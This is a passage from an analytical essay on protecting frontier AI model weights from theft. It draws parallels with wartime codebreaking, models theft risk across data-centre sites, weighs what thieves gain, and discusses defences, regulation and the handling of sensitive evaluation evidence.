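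Readers still have to trust METR's judgement. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently. The reason for the redactions is believable, since details of how a company doubled the speed of its research could be worth more to a competitor than many of its model's answers. But the public has the strongest interest in this same evidence, because it shows how quickly AI may be starting to improve itself.

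A committee of the British Parliament asked Anthropic for the full assessment in November. Pip White (2026) refused on the company's behalf on 4 December, in the letter *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White accepted that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day in a letter with the same title. Byrne (2026) accepted that there was a case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but pointed out that Anthropic could still show it to the committee in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December and wrote that the company's reasoning added to concerns that AI developers were putting competition ahead of public safety.

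Byrne has the better argument on this point. The danger Anthropic described comes from competitors reading the evidence, and a few legislators are not competitors. Each additional reader could leak it, but the officers who drew up the wartime lists of Ultra recipients dealt with that risk by choosing readers carefully and binding them to secrecy. The committee would have to accept similar limits and could not publish the evidence behind its conclusions. Voters would then rely on their representatives' judgement as well as METR's, which is still better than relying on METR's alone.

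## Whether weights face a harsher version of the problem

The need to put weights on every machine that produces answers suggests an argument that they are harder to use safely than a broken cipher:

1. A computer can run a model only if it holds the weights in usable form.
2. The most valuable uses of a model need many such computers in many places.
3. Each place gives a thief another chance.
4. A thief who gets the weights gets the model's abilities.
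5. No cover story or rationing can remove this danger without giving up most of the model's value.

Nobody seems to have published the whole argument in this form, but several writers have defended or attacked parts of it.

### Many machines or many sites

The weights have to be usable where the calculation happens, because methods for computing on encrypted weights are still too immature for large models. It is less certain that they have to be in many places. A service can keep thousands of machines in a few large buildings, although *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in an accelerator's memory, argues that inference, unlike training, must spread across rented accelerators, shared data centres and distant regions.

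One reason to spread servers out is that a nearby server answers sooner, as Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) points out. For most uses, the delay from a distant server is small. Light in optical fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a server 10,000 kilometres away adds about a tenth of a second to each round trip. That matters in a spoken conversation, but not to somebody who has given an agent several hours of work. Electricity shortages, local opposition to new data centres, and laws that require companies to keep data within a country give developers stronger reasons to spread out.

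*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes keeping a model's weights in the data centre that trained it and perhaps a few others, so that inspectors can monitor every use of the model. This would also make theft harder. But a company that served all its customers from three or four buildings could lose much of its business in an attack like the one on 1 March 2026, when Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East.

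### How the risk grows

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a thief has a 0.5% chance each year of taking the weights from any one site. If the sites are independent, the chance that he succeeds at one or more of n sites is

1 − 0.995ⁿ

This is about 2% for 4 sites and 18% for 40.

Sites that run the same software are not independent. Suppose that 0.4 percentage points of each site's 0.5% risk come from a flaw in the shared software, and 0.1 from local causes such as a bribed technician. A thief who finds the flaw can use it at any of the sites, so that part of the risk counts only once. The total is then about 0.8% for 4 sites and 4.3% for 40. Extra sites add much less risk than in the first calculation, but closing sites also reduces the risk by less.

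A thief also chooses where to attack. Forty sites with a 0.1% risk each have a combined risk of about 3.9%. Four sites have a combined risk of about 5.3% if three have the same 0.1% risk and the fourth has a 5% risk. A developer with many partners is in danger mainly because one of them is likely to be careless.

Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, describe how a colocation data centre, where several companies rent space for their servers in the same building, might be a weak site. An American developer's machines may be inches from a Chinese tenant's, and a tenant or technician who visits regularly could hide a spying device or replace a part. Such buildings make up more than 90% of public data centres but hold only about a fifth of the world's computing capacity, so a large developer should be able to keep its best models out of them. However, empty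 space is scarce, and landlords seldom say who the other tenants are. A US rule of January 2025 would have made companies keep weights on separate servers from other companies' data, but Shah and Feldman consider it effectively dead.

We cannot yet tell from experience which of these risk estimates is most accurate. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there was no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, and no leading developer appears to have confirmed one since. Suppose five developers had each run an 18% yearly risk for three years. If every theft became public, the chance of hearing about none would be only 5%. If only a quarter became public, it would be about 50%. The lack of known cases is therefore some evidence against the highest estimates, but only if companies usually notice thefts and admit them.

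### What a thief can do with the weights

In 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, who led RAND's study of weight security, explains that a thief escapes the developer's monitoring and the model's safeguards. The thief also has none of a company's legal or commercial reasons to use the model safely.

A thief still needs hardware. In an April 2025 study of 500 AI supercomputers by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, the United States had about 75% of the computing power and China 15%. Those shares may have changed since, but even a small share is enough to run a stolen model. DeepSeek said it had trained V3 on 2,048 NVIDIA accelerators, each with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, would need about 16 of them, so that cluster could run 128 copies. If each copy generated 2,000 tokens a second, the cluster could run about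 5,000 agents at 50 tokens a second each. This is far too little for a worldwide public service but plenty for a team of hackers or a research laboratory.

The hardware matters more if a model needs a lot of computing to do its best work. Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (February 2025) that rapid growth in such computing would make it less important to secure weights, because a thief would have to pay the running costs too. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (October 2025), he softened this to "somewhat" less important. The weaker claim seems right. If a hard problem took a thousand agents working in parallel, the same cluster could work on only five at a time, but that might be enough for a government with a particular target.

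Models also become outdated quickly. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025) puts models whose weights anyone can download only "a few months behind" closed ones. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026), researchers think China's use of open-weight models is closing its gap with the United States. A thief who starts copying a new model on release day, through a connection limited to 1 megabit a second, needs 93 days to take a trillion weights. If open models match the new model six months after its release, about half of the thief's lead is gone before he can run it.

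The value of the remaining lead depends on the thief. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee doubts that a state such as Russia could make money by selling public access to a stolen model, because it has too few chips to match OpenAI's prices. The weights also reveal little about how the developer trained them. Criminals have less reason to steal a model when they can download one. Casper found about 7,000 models online that people had altered to remove safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported in April that some researchers thought smaller open models could already do much of what Claude Mythos Preview could. However, public models had only partial success in later tests on flaws linked to Mythos.

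A rival developer or government could gain much more from an unreleased model. In Banerjee's example, a country that was behind could catch up by using a model that made research five times as fast. A state could also secretly use a stolen model for surveillance or weapons. Anthropic has warned that the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret and gives only to its army and security ministry. Outsiders would find it just as hard to see those agencies using a stolen model.

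*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that theft could wipe out years of technological advantage. That estimate looks too high for a model already on sale if open models are only months behind, but it could be true of one that greatly speeds up research. By contrast, Muffett, in *"Securing Model Weights" considered pointless*, expects protection to become less important, as it did for Unix source code, cryptography and copied music, which all eventually reached almost everyone. The comparison works better for a model that open rivals will soon match than for one that a single government has stolen and is keeping to itself.

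### Countermeasures and copies

A codebreaker usually loses a source because the opponent takes a countermeasure, such as changing the cipher, while a developer loses control of its weights because somebody else gets a copy. Spies have long copied codebooks too, but the victim could at least replace them.

| Event | What the holder loses | What the opponent gains | What ends that gain |
|---|---|---|---|
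| An opponent discovers that his cipher is broken and changes it | The source | Private messages | A new break by the codebreakers |
| An opponent copies a codebook | The privacy of messages in that code | The ability to read them | A new code |
| A thief copies model weights | Exclusive use of the model | A working model | Nothing the owner can do, though better models make it less useful |

In some ways a developer is better off than the codebreakers were. Its customers know that the model exists and that the company uses it, so the company needs no cover story for either fact. A rival who learns of the model cannot disable it, and the company can keep selling it even after a theft. Translators, advisers and commanders had to handle Ultra intelligence, and any of them might talk, but people can use a model without reading its weights.

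But the developer can't call back a stolen copy. The Axis learned nothing new from its photographs of Colonel Fellers's codebook once Washington had changed the code. Stolen weights still work after the developer has repaired the flaw and replaced every password, and the thief can pass them to others.

This also limits what a company can do when it only suspects a theft. The German navy ordered new rotors and settings without proof that anyone was reading Enigma, and those changes would have helped whether the cause was theft or codebreaking. A developer can protect its next model, but it has no comparable remedy for the one it may have lost.

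The thief now has a secret advantage of his own, and using it may reveal the theft. Banerjee suggests that a developer could train its model to react unusually to a secret phrase, then try the phrase on any service that seems suspiciously similar. If the developer confirmed the theft, it would probably tighten its security, so the thief might never get another model. That gives him a reason to use the model only inside his own organisation, where nobody else can test it. He has less to fear from exposure than the Allies did, though, because the stolen model would still work.

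### Protection without cover

Cover does little to protect weights, because a rival could steal them without working out why the company acted. Rationing can reduce the number of copies, but it also reduces sales. The last step of the argument omits a developer's other defences, such as limits on outgoing data and encrypted memory.

In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage, a former policy adviser at OpenAI, makes the best case that such defences can work. Brundage argues that almost nobody needs direct access to a model's weights, not even most of the company's own researchers, so engineers could turn a data centre into something like a vault, with questions and answers passing through a few well-understood channels. Brundage cites nuclear weapons and the private keys behind secure websites as valuable things that people manage to protect while keeping them ready for use.

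Nuclear weapons are not a very close comparison, because a missile normally spends its whole life unused. Cryptographic keys are closer, but a key can stay inside a small sealed device, while weights have to fill the memory of many accelerators. Organisations that vouch for websites usually keep their most important key offline and use it only to approve lesser keys for everyday work. A developer could do something similar by serving a smaller, distilled model from many sites and its largest model from only a few. At most sites, a thief could then steal only the smaller model.

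The main drawback of these protections is that they slow people down. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both OpenAI's and Anthropic's security, told the Financial Times that better protection would mean isolating systems, controlling suppliers more closely and limiting employees' access. Mehta notes that such measures could delay new models. Brundage thinks a company only a few months ahead of its nearest competitor won't accept much delay, and wants governments to help pay for cheaper methods that everyone can use. One candidate is the hardware proposed in *AI Security Priorities*, which would keep custody of the weights itself and give attackers fewer ways in.

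The five steps show that a developer cannot make its weights perfectly safe while it uses them, but it may still be able to avoid a high risk of theft without giving up most of the model's value.

### What the timing model recommends

Axelrod and Iliev's model favours constant use when the stakes never change, and commercial demand is fairly steady. Suppose an AI model earns the same amount, s, each year it is served. Using the independent risks above, the probability that it isn't stolen in a given year is 0.82 if the company serves it from 40 sites and 0.98 if the company only stores it at 4. If each year's earnings count for 0.9 of the previous year's, a model that the company serves every year is worth s / (1 − 0.9 × 0.82), or about 3.8s. Serving it this year rather than storing it reduces expected future earnings by 0.9 × 0.16 × 3.8s, or about 0.55s. This is less than the s the company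 earns by serving it this year, so the company should serve it.

This calculation treats a stolen model as worthless to its owner, which makes serving look too costly. It also leaves out the harm a thief can do, which makes serving look too cheap. Let H be the total harm from a theft, including the owner's lost sales. A year of serving adds 16 percentage points to the risk, so it is worthwhile only if

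s > 0.16 × H

The harm would have to be more than about six times the year's earnings to justify keeping the model in storage. If most of the risk came from shared software, as in the second calculation, serving would add only 3.5 percentage points to the risk, and the harm would have to be more than about 28 times the earnings.

A company has reason to count only its own part of the harm. Suppose the model earns $10 billion a year, and a theft would cost the company $5 billion and everyone else $100 billion. If serving the model raises the risk of theft by 16 percentage points, the company's expected loss is $0.8 billion, which is less than the model earns, so the company serves it. The expected loss to everyone, including the company, is $16.8 billion, which is more than the model earns. Customers may get more from the model than they pay for it, which would offset some of that loss, but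 the company could still be taking a risk that is bad for the public. This is a good reason for regulation. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said that AI companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more" about security.

### Uses with rare, high stakes

Few ordinary uses of a model are worth waiting for. A customer's next question will be worth about as much as the last one, and the model will be out of date within a year or two, so a company that held it back would probably lose most of the model's value.

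Research is different because a company can do it at a few sites without serving customers. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic said in August 2026 it had no plans to release a stronger model, called "Model 2" in its risk report. Keeping a model inside the company limits where it runs, but the company can still use it every day, so it is not rationing the model by saving it for a great occasion.

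Anthropic also said it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. That is a problem for any rule based on stakes, because a developer that cannot measure its model's abilities doesn't know what a thief would get, whereas Axelrod and Iliev's holder knows what he would gain by using his resource today.

Rationing makes most sense for a model that can do rare and dangerous work that no open model can do, such as searching for a weakness in a widely used cipher. A government might need the model for only a few days, on a few machines, and could then remove the weights from them. Offering the same ability to every customer would put copies of the weights on many more machines and let customers look for the weakness themselves.

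Once the search succeeds, the result is itself a secret. On 2 December 2026, US agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some ciphers in current use. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to move faster to encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Faisal adds that eight large technology companies urged everyone to make the same change.

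The agencies published a warning but not the method, so they helped users without showing attackers what to do. A government that used such a discovery to read foreign messages would face the same problems as the wartime codebreakers. It would need cover for anything it did with the messages, and its opponent could stop it from reading new ones by changing ciphers. But a new cipher would not protect messages that others had already recorded, and according to the NSA, foreign adversaries are now collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later.
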